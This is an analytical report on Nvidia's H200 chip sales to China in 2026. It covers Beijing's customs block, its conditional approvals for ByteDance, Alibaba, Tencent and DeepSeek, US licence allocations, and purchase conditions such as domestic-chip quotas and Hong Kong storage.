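Customs deals with goods when they arrive, so an instruction not to admit H200s would on its face stop chips ordered in December as well as those ordered later. According to The American Bazaar, Nvidia had planned to send a first batch of about 40,000 to 80,000 chips from stock before mid-February. These would have been the first affected if the instruction had remained in place and BIS had licensed them in time.

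Whether customers stood to lose money is disputed. Before the block, two people told Reuters that Nvidia was requiring Chinese customers to pay in full when they ordered, with no right to cancel, get a refund or change the specification. In special cases a customer could offer commercial insurance or assets as security instead of cash. The newsletter TechSoda, summarising the story, said Nvidia was trying to protect itself after losing as much as $5.5 billion on H20 stock when Washington suddenly banned that chip. The Information also reported that some Chinese server makers had placed non-refundable orders.

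Nvidia denied this. Braun reports that a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware the company did not require upfront payment and would never ask customers to pay for products they did not receive. If Reuters' sources were right, a customer with 10,000 chips on order at $27,000 each had $270 million at risk from a decision by its own government. On Nvidia's account, the customer could wait, and Nvidia would be left with the unsold chips.

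### The halt at Nvidia's suppliers

On 16 January the Financial Times, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported that suppliers of H200 parts had paused production after China blocked shipments of the chip. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Nvidia did not immediately respond to its request for comment (Reuters' *Nvidia H200 chip parts suppliers halt output after China blocks shipments* (2026)).

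The suppliers that stopped production included makers of the printed circuit boards that hold the chips. They had been working around the clock for deliveries that could begin as early as March, according to *Nvidia suppliers halt H200 output after China blocks chip shipments* (2026), a summary by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. Nvidia had increased production after Trump's December announcement and expected more than a million orders from Chinese customers.

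The suppliers had good reason to pause work within days. A circuit board designed for the H200 is hard to sell to anyone else, and American customers were moving to newer Nvidia chips, so a supplier that kept working risked being left with parts it couldn't sell. It is unclear from the published summaries how many suppliers paused or whether Nvidia told them to. Their decision is weak evidence of what Beijing intended, because they would have had reason to pause whether they expected the block to last a month or a year.

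Nvidia may still have been able to supply its first approved customers despite the halt, because its reported stock in December was larger than the number of chips that Beijing approved in late January. Orders beyond that stock depended on restarting production, which would take time and a reason to believe that the chips would get through customs. According to a later Financial Times report, also based on two people and summarised by Asia Times, Nvidia turned its attention to its newer Vera Rubin hardware because it could not stay in "regulatory limbo" between the two governments.

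## The approval for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent

On 23 January, nine days after Reuters reported the customs order, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had told the country's largest technology companies they could prepare orders for the H200. People familiar with the matter said regulators had recently given Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance approval "in principle" (*China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms to Ready Nvidia H200 Orders*, republished by Advisor Perspectives, 2026). The three companies could now discuss details with officials, such as how many chips they needed.

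This did not yet give the companies permission to buy. Officials had not settled the quantities, and they planned to require companies to buy some domestic chips as a condition but had not decided how many. Bloomberg took the news to mean that Beijing was close to a formal approval. Investors seem to have agreed, because Nvidia's shares rose by as much as 2.6% in New York. Nvidia declined to comment, and China's commerce ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's request.

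Bloomberg noted that its account conflicted with the recent reports of a block. Both could be true, though, if officials were blocking imports while they decided who could buy the chip and how many. That would also fit Nikkei Asia's report of 15 January that purchase rules were being prepared.

### Jensen Huang's visit

Huang arrived in Shanghai on the day of the Bloomberg report. He inspected Nvidia's new office there and answered questions from employees, according to TechNode's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang visits China, inspects new Shanghai office* (2026). Nvidia had nearly 4,000 staff in China, more than half of them at its Shanghai research centre. Huang went on to Beijing on 25 January.

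Sources told China Daily that Huang had come to Shanghai for a New Year gathering with employees and to meet important Chinese clients (Ma, 2026, *Nvidia CEO visiting Shanghai as US eases curbs on H200 chips*). *Nvidia CEO in Shanghai amid China regulatory headwinds* (2026), a wire story published by Michael West Media, describes the timing as routine. Huang also saw government officials during the trip, as he told reporters when he reached Taipei on 29 January.

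Reuters later reported that Beijing had granted the approvals during this visit, but regulators had already given their approval in principle before Huang arrived. Bloomberg Tax (2026) dates an updated version of the Bloomberg story to 2:40 p.m. UTC on 23 January, or 10:40 p.m. in Beijing, and Huang did not reach the capital until two days later. His meetings there may have affected when officials took the next step, but they cannot have started the process. Beijing had probably heard Nvidia's case long before, since Huang had made several trips to China in 2025 and met the commerce minister that July.

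### Three versions of the Reuters story

Reuters broke the news of the approval on 28 January, Beijing time, and expanded the story as more people confirmed it. The earliest version, Reuters' *China Approves Import of First Batch of Nvidia H200 Chips* (2026), cited two people, who would not name the companies. TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026) carried a longer version with three sources. The Standard carried the fullest version, with four sources for the approval and a fifth who described how customers were responding.

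| | First version | Second version | Fullest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources for the approval | Two | Three | Four |
| Number of chips | "Several hundred thousand" | More than 400,000, from two of the three sources | More than 400,000 |
| Companies | Three internet companies, unnamed | ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent | ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent |
| Terms | None reported | Domestic-chip quota under discussion | Conditions, which officials were still deciding |
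| Customers' response to the approvals | None reported | None reported | Fifth source: not yet turning them into purchase orders |
| Who said it happened during Huang's visit | Both sources | "The sources" | One source |

The additional sources made the number and the names more reliable, but they also made the approval look weaker. Only the fullest version reported that the terms were unsettled and that customers were holding back. Readers of the earlier versions would have thought the three companies could go ahead.

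Some accounts blurred the difference even when the fuller version was available. HotHardware's *China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA H200 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit* says China approved 400,000 chip "orders", but later reports that customers had not placed any. Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) says China has begun to allow purchases and treats this as a sign of warmer relations before a visit Trump planned for April.

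A second outlet reported much the same approval the next day. MLex's *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026) names Alibaba and ByteDance among several companies with initial approvals for "several hundred thousand" chips, on condition that they buy Nvidia and domestic chips in a fixed ratio. MLex presents this as its own reporting. Including Bloomberg's story of 23 January, three news organisations gave broadly consistent accounts, though they may have shared some sources.

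### What Beijing granted

The approval let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy more than 400,000 H200s in total. Reuters' sources described it as a first batch and said other companies were queuing for later ones. They did not say how many companies would get an approval, and Reuters could not establish how officials chose them. None of the reports gave a deadline for using the approval, so it is unclear whether the 400,000 chips were meant to last the companies a few months or the whole year.

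None of the reports divided the total between the three companies. An equal split would give each about 133,000 chips, but nothing suggests that officials divided it equally. The closest thing to a breakdown is a Bloomberg report from 8 January, before the block, that Alibaba and ByteDance were each ready to order more than 200,000 chips (as The Decoder relays it). Those two orders alone would have used up about 400,000:

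2 × 200,000 = 400,000

This appears to match the approved total but leaves almost nothing for Tencent, which Reuters names as one of the three buyers. Unless the true total was well above 400,000, at least one of the companies must have received less than it wanted. In December, Nvidia had applied for American licences to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, which also suggests a shortfall.

### Why this was not yet a purchase

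A company with an approval could not decide whether the H200s were worth buying until officials settled the conditions. If it had to buy domestic chips as well, for example, the real cost of the H200s would depend on how many domestic chips it had to buy and whether it could use them. The company would also have to plan its data centres around two kinds of hardware with different software.

Reuters' fifth source said that the Chinese approvals were too restrictive and that customers were not yet placing purchase orders under them. This is one person's account, and Reuters did not report which terms the customers objected to. It is plausible because officials were still deciding the terms, and a buyer that expects better terms has a reason to wait.

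Even if the companies had ordered chips that week, Nvidia also could not have shipped them to China, because it had no US licence for the H200 until February. Reuters mentioned the January customs order in its story but did not report that officials had withdrawn it. An approved company would presumably have expected customs to make an exception for its chips, but it would have had to rely on customs to honour another agency's decision.

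Nvidia had still sold no H200s to China in late February, Bloomberg Government reported. The first sign of purchases came in March, when Nvidia said it had received orders from Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia has received POs from Chinese customers*.

### What Huang said in Taipei

Nvidia did not respond to Reuters before the story came out. Huang responded to reporters at an airport in Taipei on 29 January. He called the report "fake news" and said that Beijing was still deciding and Nvidia had no orders from Chinese customers, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia H200 China sales await Beijing nod* (2026).

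Much of this is compatible with Reuters' report of the approval. Reuters' fifth source said that customers were not yet turning their approvals into purchase orders, although the same story repeated an earlier Reuters report that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s. If officials were still working out the conditions, Huang could also fairly say that they were "still deciding". The Standard's *Nvidia CEO says purchase orders not formal declaration will signal Chinese approval* reports that in early January he named purchase orders as the sign of approval, and by that test China had not approved anything yet.

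The disagreement is over whether officials had given the three companies any approval. Nvidia was not the applicant on the Chinese side, so Huang may not have known everything officials had told its customers. He also had reason to be careful, because Beijing was still setting the terms and might not have wanted an American executive to announce its decision. His denial therefore does little to weaken an account with four sources, though it is good evidence that Nvidia had no firm orders.

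Huang also said that "the actual license for H200 is being finalised", which Business Recorder's *Nvidia's CEO says China is still finalising license for H200* (2026) takes in its headline to mean a Chinese licence. But in his next sentence Huang said he hoped that "also the Chinese government" would allow the sales. The word "also" suggests that he was thinking of two permissions and that the licence was the American one. This would fit the timing, because BIS granted Nvidia its first H200 licence the following month.

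### How the approval compares with Chinese demand

The usual yardstick for the approval is a Reuters story from 31 December. Two people told the agency that Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock (Reuters' *Nvidia Approaches TSMC re China Demand for H200 AI Chips* (2025)). A third person said that Nvidia had asked TSMC to start making more. On these figures, Beijing had approved about a fifth of what Chinese companies wanted:

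400,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 20%

The approval probably covered a larger share of the three companies' demand than this. Most of the two million orders came from major Chinese internet companies, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025), but other buyers placed some of them. If ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had together ordered 1.2 million, for example, the approval would have covered a third of their demand. Reuters did not report how many each company had ordered.

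It is also uncertain how firm the two million orders were. Huang's statement on 29 January that Nvidia had no orders from China seems to contradict them. Most likely, the companies had told Nvidia how many chips they wanted, or had reserved them, without signing formal purchase orders. Customers in that situation have an incentive to ask for too much, because supply is short and a request commits them to little. The Financial Times gave a lower figure in mid-January, reporting that Nvidia expected more than one million orders from Chinese customers, according to Maliarenko's report for Oninvest. The approval would cover about 40% of one million orders.

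Nvidia could have supplied all 400,000 approved chips from stock. About 100,000 of the 700,000 chips it had in stock were GH200s, which combine a Hopper chip with an Nvidia CPU. The approval would have used two thirds of the remaining 600,000 or so ordinary H200s. Only the orders beyond the stock, around 1.3 million chips, needed new production.

The reports of Chinese orders put the price at about $27,000 a chip. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia asks TSMC to expand H200 production amid strong demand in China* (2025) multiplies this by two million to get more than $54 billion for all the orders. For the chips that Beijing approved, the sum is:

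400,000 × $27,000 = $10.8 billion

HotHardware uses a price of $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, for a total of $12 billion to $16 billion. The $27,000 price is the better guide because it comes from reporting on these particular customers. If that was also the chips' import value, the American tariff on them would be $2.7 billion.

Huang had said that AI chips in China could bring in $50 billion in the coming years, so even this first batch would have been a substantial start. Its 400,000 H200s would also have let the three companies do as many calculations per second as about 2.7 million H20s, since each H200 is 6.7 times as fast as an H20.

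### How the approval compares with US licences

The three companies could not have bought all 400,000 chips under the licences that Washington had granted by May. The Next Web names all three among the companies that could buy up to 75,000 H200s each, so their combined allowance was:

3 × 75,000 = 225,000

This is 175,000 fewer than Beijing had reportedly approved. Even if Chinese officials had dropped every condition in May and the companies had ordered all the chips they were allowed to, Nvidia could lawfully have shipped only a little over half of them.

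Tencent's allowance may have been larger. Records from the House Foreign Affairs Committee list 150,000 chips for the company, though AsiaOne says that figure covers both Nvidia and AMD chips. Even if all 150,000 were H200s, the three companies would have had licences for only 300,000. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), an August article for Tom's Hardware, gives a higher allowance of up to 100,000 chips per company, which would also total 300,000.

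| Measure | Number of chips | Beijing's 400,000 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese orders, according to Reuters | 2,000,000 | 20% |
| Chinese orders that Nvidia expected, according to the Financial Times | 1,000,000 | 40% |
| Nvidia's stock in December 2025 | 700,000 | 57% |
| US licences for the three companies, higher estimate | 300,000 | 133% |
| US licences for the three companies by May 2026 | 225,000 | 178% |

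BIS had approved almost 580,000 Nvidia chips for China by May, more than enough to cover Beijing's first batch. The shortfall arose because BIS had divided them among about ten buyers. Chinese officials could not have planned around this in January, because Bloomberg first reported in March that Washington was considering a limit for each company.

The three companies might have bought the remaining approved chips later, under further US licences, if Beijing had kept the approval in force. If the approved total were split equally, BIS would have had to raise each company's allowance from 75,000 chips to about 133,000.

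## DeepSeek's conditional approval

On 30 January 2026, two days after its first report on ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, Reuters reported that China had also given DeepSeek permission to buy H200s. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up, became famous in early 2025 for models that rivalled leading American ones but took far less computing to build. Reuters' sources were two people familiar with the matter, according to The Standard's *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips*.

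The two sources also said that the industry and commerce ministries had approved all four companies, subject to conditions that officials were still finalising. One source said that the NDRC, the state planning agency, was deciding those conditions. None of the three agencies answered Reuters' questions.

Reuters did not report how many chips DeepSeek could buy. The 400,000 in its earlier story covered only the other three companies, so DeepSeek's chips would presumably be on top of that. It is also unclear whether officials approved DeepSeek after the others or Reuters only learned of the approval later.

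Nvidia did not comment on DeepSeek's approval, and DeepSeek did not reply to Reuters. The story repeated Huang's statement in Taipei that Nvidia had not heard about any approvals, but he made it on 29 January, before the DeepSeek news came out.

Trivium China's *Did Beijing just approve H200 imports for DeepSeek?* (3 February 2026) treated the approval as an open question. By March, Reuters was calling all four January approvals "preliminary", in a story LexisNexis republished as *Chinese authorities approve Nvidia's H200 AI chip sales, source says*. The word fits what the sources had described, because DeepSeek could not yet know what it would have to do in return for the chips.

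### Why DeepSeek wanted H200s

DeepSeek owes much of its reputation for efficiency to V3, a language model it released in December 2024. In its technical report on V3, the company put the full training at 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800, where a GPU hour is one chip running for one hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 of the chips, so the training took about eight weeks:

2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,361 hours, or 57 days

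This covers only the final training of one model. DeepSeek also needed chips for earlier experiments, and it needs them to run its models for users. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) describes Chinese AI developers in general as struggling to find enough computing power for training and inference.

An efficient developer also gets more out of each extra chip. Even if an H200 were no faster than an H800, 10,000 H200s could supply V3's training hours in under 12 days:

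2,788,000 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 279 hours

A larger group of chips loses some time to communication, so the real figure would be somewhat higher. DeepSeek could still use the time saved to run more experiments or train a much larger model.

The H200 would suit DeepSeek's existing software because it belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H800. It also has more memory and faster links between chips. DeepSeek reportedly failed to complete a training run on Huawei chips, which suggests that switching to Chinese chips would be harder.

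The approval came too late to help train DeepSeek's next model, V4, which The Information expected in mid-February. DeepSeek could have used H200s to run V4 for its users or to train later models.

### The chips DeepSeek had already used

DeepSeek's use of H800s does not show that it broke US export controls. The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* explains that Nvidia could sell the chip in China until 2023, so DeepSeek could have bought its H800s before then and kept using them.

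The US House Select Committee on China also concluded that Nvidia's H20 was instrumental in DeepSeek's R1 (*Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review*, 2025). R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. This relies heavily on memory, which is the H20's strength. Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence until April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1.

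A more serious claim, reported by The Information in December 2025, is that DeepSeek used chips that Nvidia could not legally sell to China. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, cited the report in a letter about Trump's H200 decision (Moolenaar (2025)). If the report is true, DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips without either government's approval.

In May 2026, TrendForce, citing Reuters, reported that DeepSeek was increasingly emphasising its reliance on Chinese-developed chips. By July, The Straits Times had carried a report that DeepSeek was developing its own chip. DeepSeek may still have wanted H200s, because a company can run finished models on Chinese chips but prefer Nvidia's for training.

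### Nvidia's technical help

Washington's concern about DeepSeek began well before the approval. In April 2025, Moolenaar and the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, released a report that called the company a serious threat to national security, and they demanded answers from Nvidia about DeepSeek's chips (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025).

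The House Select Committee on China (2026) published a letter from Moolenaar to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that drew on internal documents Nvidia had given the committee. The letter is dated 28 January, so Moolenaar, a senior lawmaker, was already using DeepSeek as an argument against H200 sales two days before Reuters reported the company's approval. Reuters noted that any purchase by DeepSeek could draw scrutiny in Congress.

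Moolenaar wrote that Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek train its models much more efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". He also quoted an internal Nvidia report that it had taken only 2.788 million H800 hours to train V3. In his view, this help undermined the purpose of the export controls by letting DeepSeek nearly match the best American models with weaker chips.

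Both quotations are weak evidence of this, because almost the same words appear in DeepSeek's public technical report on V3. There, "co-design" means that DeepSeek designed its algorithms and software to suit its chips. It does not mean that Nvidia and DeepSeek designed the model together, as the headline of Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) might suggest. Nvidia's staff may have been repeating what DeepSeek had published. They may also have given substantial help, but the quotations do not show how much.

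The documents also describe a proposal to offer DeepSeek's models as an Nvidia NIM, a package that businesses can easily run on Nvidia hardware. This would have brought DeepSeek more users and given customers more reason to buy Nvidia's chips, but it would not have given DeepSeek more computing power. Nvidia's engineers also used DeepSeek's R1 to write small programs that control how a chip carries out part of a language model's calculations.

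Moolenaar did not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law. He acknowledged that DeepSeek had looked like a civilian research laboratory, was not on any US blacklist and had received "standard technical support".

### The claims about military use

Moolenaar's main argument was that DeepSeek later turned out to have military users. The H200 rule requires exporters to certify that their chips will not serve the military. If Nvidia could not foresee DeepSeek's military use, he argued, it could not reliably certify this for any Chinese buyer. He wanted the rule strictly enforced even if that stopped all H200 exports to China.

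His evidence came mostly from research organisations. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, had reported that Chinese military hospitals and units planning for wartime mobilisation were using DeepSeek's models. The Jamestown Foundation had studied procurement documents and state media. It reported that the military was testing tools based on DeepSeek for command and intelligence work, and that police were building DeepSeek's models into surveillance systems.

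Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a military hospital can run one on its own computers without the company's help or knowledge. The military's use of the models therefore does not show that DeepSeek works for the military. Reuters reported in 2025 that US officials believed the company was aiding China's military, which would be more serious than the military using a free model.

Moolenaar's argument does not depend on DeepSeek's intentions. If H200s help a company build a better model and the company publishes it, the Chinese military can use the model without using the chips itself. The January rule mainly controls who may use the chips, and its condition on transferring trained models does not seem to cover a developer that buys H200s only for its own work.

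Moolenaar asked the Commerce Department to issue guidance that would prevent the kind of access the military had gained through DeepSeek, and to brief him by 13 February. Preventing such access would probably mean limiting what buyers can publish. The same problem would arise with Alibaba's published models.

His letter also raised a concern about Americans using DeepSeek's models. The security firm CrowdStrike had found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. CrowdStrike could not determine why. Moolenaar used this to call for restrictions on Chinese models in the United States, but the finding has little bearing on whether Nvidia should sell chips to China.

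Nvidia responded that China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications" and that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. The military could have enough chips even though Chinese AI companies are short of them, because it may need far fewer. But Moolenaar was concerned about military use of a model trained on Nvidia's chips, and the military's own supply of chips would not prevent that. The statement, as Reuters quoted it, also did not address Nvidia's technical help to DeepSeek.

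The Chinese embassy in Washington said it opposed stretching the concept of national security too far. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' request for comment, which came outside business hours in China.

### DeepSeek and the US licensing records

Nvidia also needed an American licence to sell H200s directly to DeepSeek. The US records from May 2026, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November, are the best evidence of whether Nvidia had one. EconoTimes lists many of the approved buyers, and DeepSeek is not among them.

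| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Total for these buyers | 272,000 | 300,000 |

The list also shows how Tencent got 150,000 chips when the reported limit was 75,000. Half were Nvidia chips for Tencent itself, and half were AMD chips for a subsidiary.

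These buyers account for 572,000 of the 879,868 approved chips, which leaves 307,868 for others. Almost all of those must be Nvidia chips, because the Washington Post counted nearly 580,000 Nvidia chips in total. With a limit of 75,000 per company, Nvidia would have to have at least five more customers. JD.com is probably one, since The Next Web named it among the companies that the US government had cleared.

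DeepSeek could be another, but this is unlikely. The committee wanted to draw attention to buyers it considered dangerous, and DeepSeek would have been an obvious example. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) covers the committee's complaints at length without mentioning DeepSeek.

It is not publicly known whether Nvidia applied to sell to DeepSeek. Companies had requested more than 2.5 million chips that BIS had not approved by May, and those requests could include an application for DeepSeek. BIS told CNBC that it had given Congress information on denials as well as approvals, so lawmakers may know whether it denied such an application. The records date from 11 May, and BIS could also have approved DeepSeek since then.

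DeepSeek might not need a licence in its own name. It could rent H200s from a Chinese cloud company that had a licence, as long as Nvidia's application listed DeepSeek among that company's intended customers. The published lists of buyers would not show this arrangement.

### A second permission in July

On 8 July, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they would be allowed to buy a limited number of H200s. The report cited two people familiar with the matter. To get approval, each company had to tell officials how many chips it needed and why, according to The Straits Times.

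DeepSeek's second request suggests that it had been unable to use its January approval. If officials had settled the conditions and let it buy, it would have had little reason to ask again unless it had used up its first allowance. That is very unlikely, because Nvidia had still earned nothing from H200 sales to China by May. The July report also gave no figure for DeepSeek.

No delivery to DeepSeek is publicly known. In August, Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* named two other companies as the first recipients. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that one person told Reuters in November that several unnamed major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. DeepSeek was probably not one of them, because it is an AI developer and not a major internet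 company.

Three people also told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had reached China through intermediaries and indirect routes. They did not say who received the chips, and DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

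## The conditions Beijing attached to purchases

China never published the terms on which companies could buy H200s. The known terms come from news reports published between December 2025 and November 2026, most of which rely on two or three anonymous sources. Some describe rules companies had to follow, and others describe proposals that officials discussed and may have dropped.

### How the terms changed between January and August

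Chinese regulators were discussing limited access to the H200 within a day of Trump's announcement, two people told the Financial Times (Reuters' *Beijing to Limit Use of Nvidia H200 Chips* (2025)). The Information reported that the NDRC and MIIT called Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to emergency meetings on 10 December 2025 and asked how many H200s they wanted (Tom's Hardware's *China holds 'emergency meetings' to discuss Nvidia H200 purchases*). The officials promised a decision after compiling the answers.

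Seven weeks later, when Reuters reported the approvals for more than 400,000 chips, officials still had not settled the conditions. In May, Chinese companies with US licences pulled back from buying after guidance from Beijing, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Approves NVIDIA H200 Sales to 10 Chinese Firms* (2026), which summarises Reuters. Changes on the American side had prompted the guidance, but it was unclear which ones (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*).

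On 8 July, The Information reported that China planned to let its largest AI companies buy a limited number of H200s. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, cites a separate source who gave the South China Morning Post a similar account. Officials had not fixed the total, but it might be fewer than 200,000 chips. A single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors, according to The Straits Times.

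Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026) quotes The Information's report that the total was "less than half what the companies requested early this year". This implies that the companies requested around 400,000 chips or more, close to the number Reuters reported in January. The July plan therefore looks like a reduced version of the January approval, and probably did not add to it.

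The Information also wrote in July that Beijing had not yet given companies permission to buy. Reuters had reported an approval in January, but companies could not use it while its conditions were unsettled.

In August, the Financial Times reported that the first small batches had entered the mainland and that Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their chips elsewhere.

| | Late January | July plan | August practice |
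|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More than 400,000 for three companies | Possibly fewer than 200,000 in total | Batches of about 10,000 per company into the mainland |
| Chinese chips | Quota under discussion | Preferred for inference | No new rule reported |
| Permitted use | Undecided | Training, on public data | Training |
| Location | No rule reported | No rule reported | Mostly outside the mainland |
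| Who decided | NDRC, setting the conditions | Unnamed officials, after each company explained its needs | NDRC, purchase by purchase |

The Financial Times reported that Washington allowed each company to buy at most 100,000 chips. It is unclear whether the July total included chips that companies would keep in Hong Kong. If it did, two companies buying the maximum would have used it up. By November, Beijing had still not approved large-volume imports into the mainland, according to sources cited in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

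### A quota of Chinese chips

Officials discussed at least two versions of a quota. In one, which Reuters reported before the January approvals, a company would have to buy domestic chips in a set ratio to its H200s. The other, which The Information reported in December, would have capped a company's Nvidia purchases relative to the domestic chips it had bought or planned to buy. The second version would be easier to meet for a company that already owns many Huawei chips, because its past purchases would count.

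On 7 January, The Information expected Beijing to make domestic chip purchases mandatory, according to RTÉ. Bloomberg's report of 23 January was less definite, saying officials would "encourage" such purchases as a condition of approval (Advisor Perspectives). On 28 January, Reuters described the quota as still under discussion. Only MLex reported a ratio, 70:30, on 29 January.

The evidence that Beijing adopted a quota is thin, and the main reports of the July and August terms do not mention one. Officials may have decided that a quota was unnecessary, since companies would have to buy plenty of Chinese chips anyway if they had to use them for inference.

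A quota can make an H200 much more expensive without changing its price. Suppose, purely as a hypothetical example, that officials required one Chinese chip for every two H200s and that the Chinese chip cost $20,000. A company that wanted 10,000 H200s at $27,000 each would pay:

10,000 × $27,000 = $270 million for the H200s

5,000 × $20,000 = $100 million for the Chinese chips

If the company had no use for the Chinese chips, it would have spent $370 million to get 10,000 useful ones, or $37,000 per H200. If it would have bought the Chinese chips anyway, the quota would cost it nothing. Most buyers would fall somewhere in between, and the effective cost of each H200 would be:

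H200 price + ratio × (price of a Chinese chip − its value to the buyer)

For a buyer that valued each Chinese chip at $10,000, this gives:

$27,000 + 0.5 × ($20,000 − $10,000) = $32,000

The value would depend largely on how much software the company had to adapt to the Chinese chips. An internet company with a lot of inference to run could justify that work more easily than a laboratory that only wanted a training cluster.

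The added cost depends even more on which chip makes up the larger share. At the same hypothetical price, buying 30 Chinese chips for every 70 H200s would add at most about $8,600 to the cost of each H200, while buying 70 for every 30 H200s could add up to about $46,700.

### Explaining why a Chinese chip would not do

In August 2025, MIIT and other regulators asked companies including Alibaba and ByteDance why they needed Nvidia's H20 when there were domestic alternatives (Wu and Olcott, 2025, *China tells Alibaba, ByteDance to justify purchases of Nvidia AI chips*, Financial Times). Officials questioned buyers again about the H200. At the December meetings they asked about quantities, and by July a company had to state how many chips it wanted and why to get approval.

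Feng, citing The Information, writes that companies had to explain why they needed the Nvidia chip rather than a local one. The Information's two sources described this as part of the approval process, which makes it better established than the quota. The reports do not specify whether the explanation had to be written or what evidence officials would accept.

The requirement put the burden of proof on the buyer. A company could make a good case for training a large model, because even Beijing's officials seem to have accepted that Chinese chips were not ready to replace Nvidia's for that work. It would have had more trouble justifying purchases for inference, which many companies were already running on domestic hardware. The requirement was also awkward for Alibaba, which designs AI chips and would have had to explain why its own were not good enough.

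### Approval by the NDRC, one purchase at a time

In January, one Reuters source said the NDRC was deciding the conditions for the approved companies. By August, the NDRC was approving individual purchases. Tom's Hardware says every purchase requires this approval. NDRC approval is the most firmly established of the Chinese conditions.

Orders placed through distributors also needed approval. In mid-August, Lenovo and other Nvidia partners told Chinese customers that they could again order products containing H200s, but the NDRC still had to approve each order separately, according to *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* (Goel, 2026). TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026) says the approval process covered all server orders.

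A company therefore had to seek new approval each time it wanted more chips. If it received 10,000 and wanted another 10,000 for the same cluster, the NDRC could refuse or change the terms. The company might then have paid for a building, power supply and network designed for twice as many chips as it could get.

Case-by-case decisions also let the NDRC favour particular buyers. *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, a comment from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes Beijing as letting a few important developers of large models import H200s while directing other companies to domestic suppliers.

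### Nvidia chips for training, Chinese chips for inference

In January, Tom's Hardware suggested that under a quota, companies could run their finished models on the Chinese chips and keep the H200s for training. By July this division of work was part of the government's plan, according to The Information.

Summaries of that report differ on how strict the condition was. Trivium China says the H200s were for training only. Reuters, in a later summary carried by AsiaOne, says that companies could buy the chips for training and that Beijing wanted them to "prioritise" Chinese processors for inference. Under Reuters' wording, a company could presumably still run some inference on H200s if it had no suitable Chinese chips.

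Trivium China also quotes a rule that companies could use the H200s only to process public data, and not "sensitive data such as Chinese customer information". This would prevent ByteDance, for example, from training a model on its users' private messages. It would also rule out much inference, even without a separate rule against it, because a chatbot has to process whatever its users type, including their personal details. Officials had earlier considered restricting whole sectors, and one proposal in December would have barred the H200 from finance and energy.

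Enforcing either rule would be hard. The same H200 can train models and answer users' questions, and an inspector could not tell from the hardware which it was being used for. Training also now involves a lot of inference, since developers often have a model generate many answers and then train it on the best ones. None of the reports describes inspections. Officials may have relied on companies to keep to their stated purpose because the companies would soon need another approval.

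Many companies were already dividing the work roughly this way. The Financial Times reported that Chinese AI companies increasingly used domestic chips for inference but that most still relied on Nvidia's for training, according to Goel. The rule would still disadvantage them, because the H200 is particularly good at inference.

### Keeping most of the chips in Hong Kong

The Financial Times, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported on 18 August that Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their US-licensed H200s outside the mainland. Regulators pointed the companies to Hong Kong.

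The summaries differ on whether this was permission or an instruction. The Standard, carrying Reuters, says regulators told companies they could ship the chips to Hong Kong and use them there. Engadget's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (2026) says the authorities told them to send their orders there. The difference was small for a company that could get only 10,000 chips into the mainland, since Hong Kong was the only place Beijing had offered for the rest.

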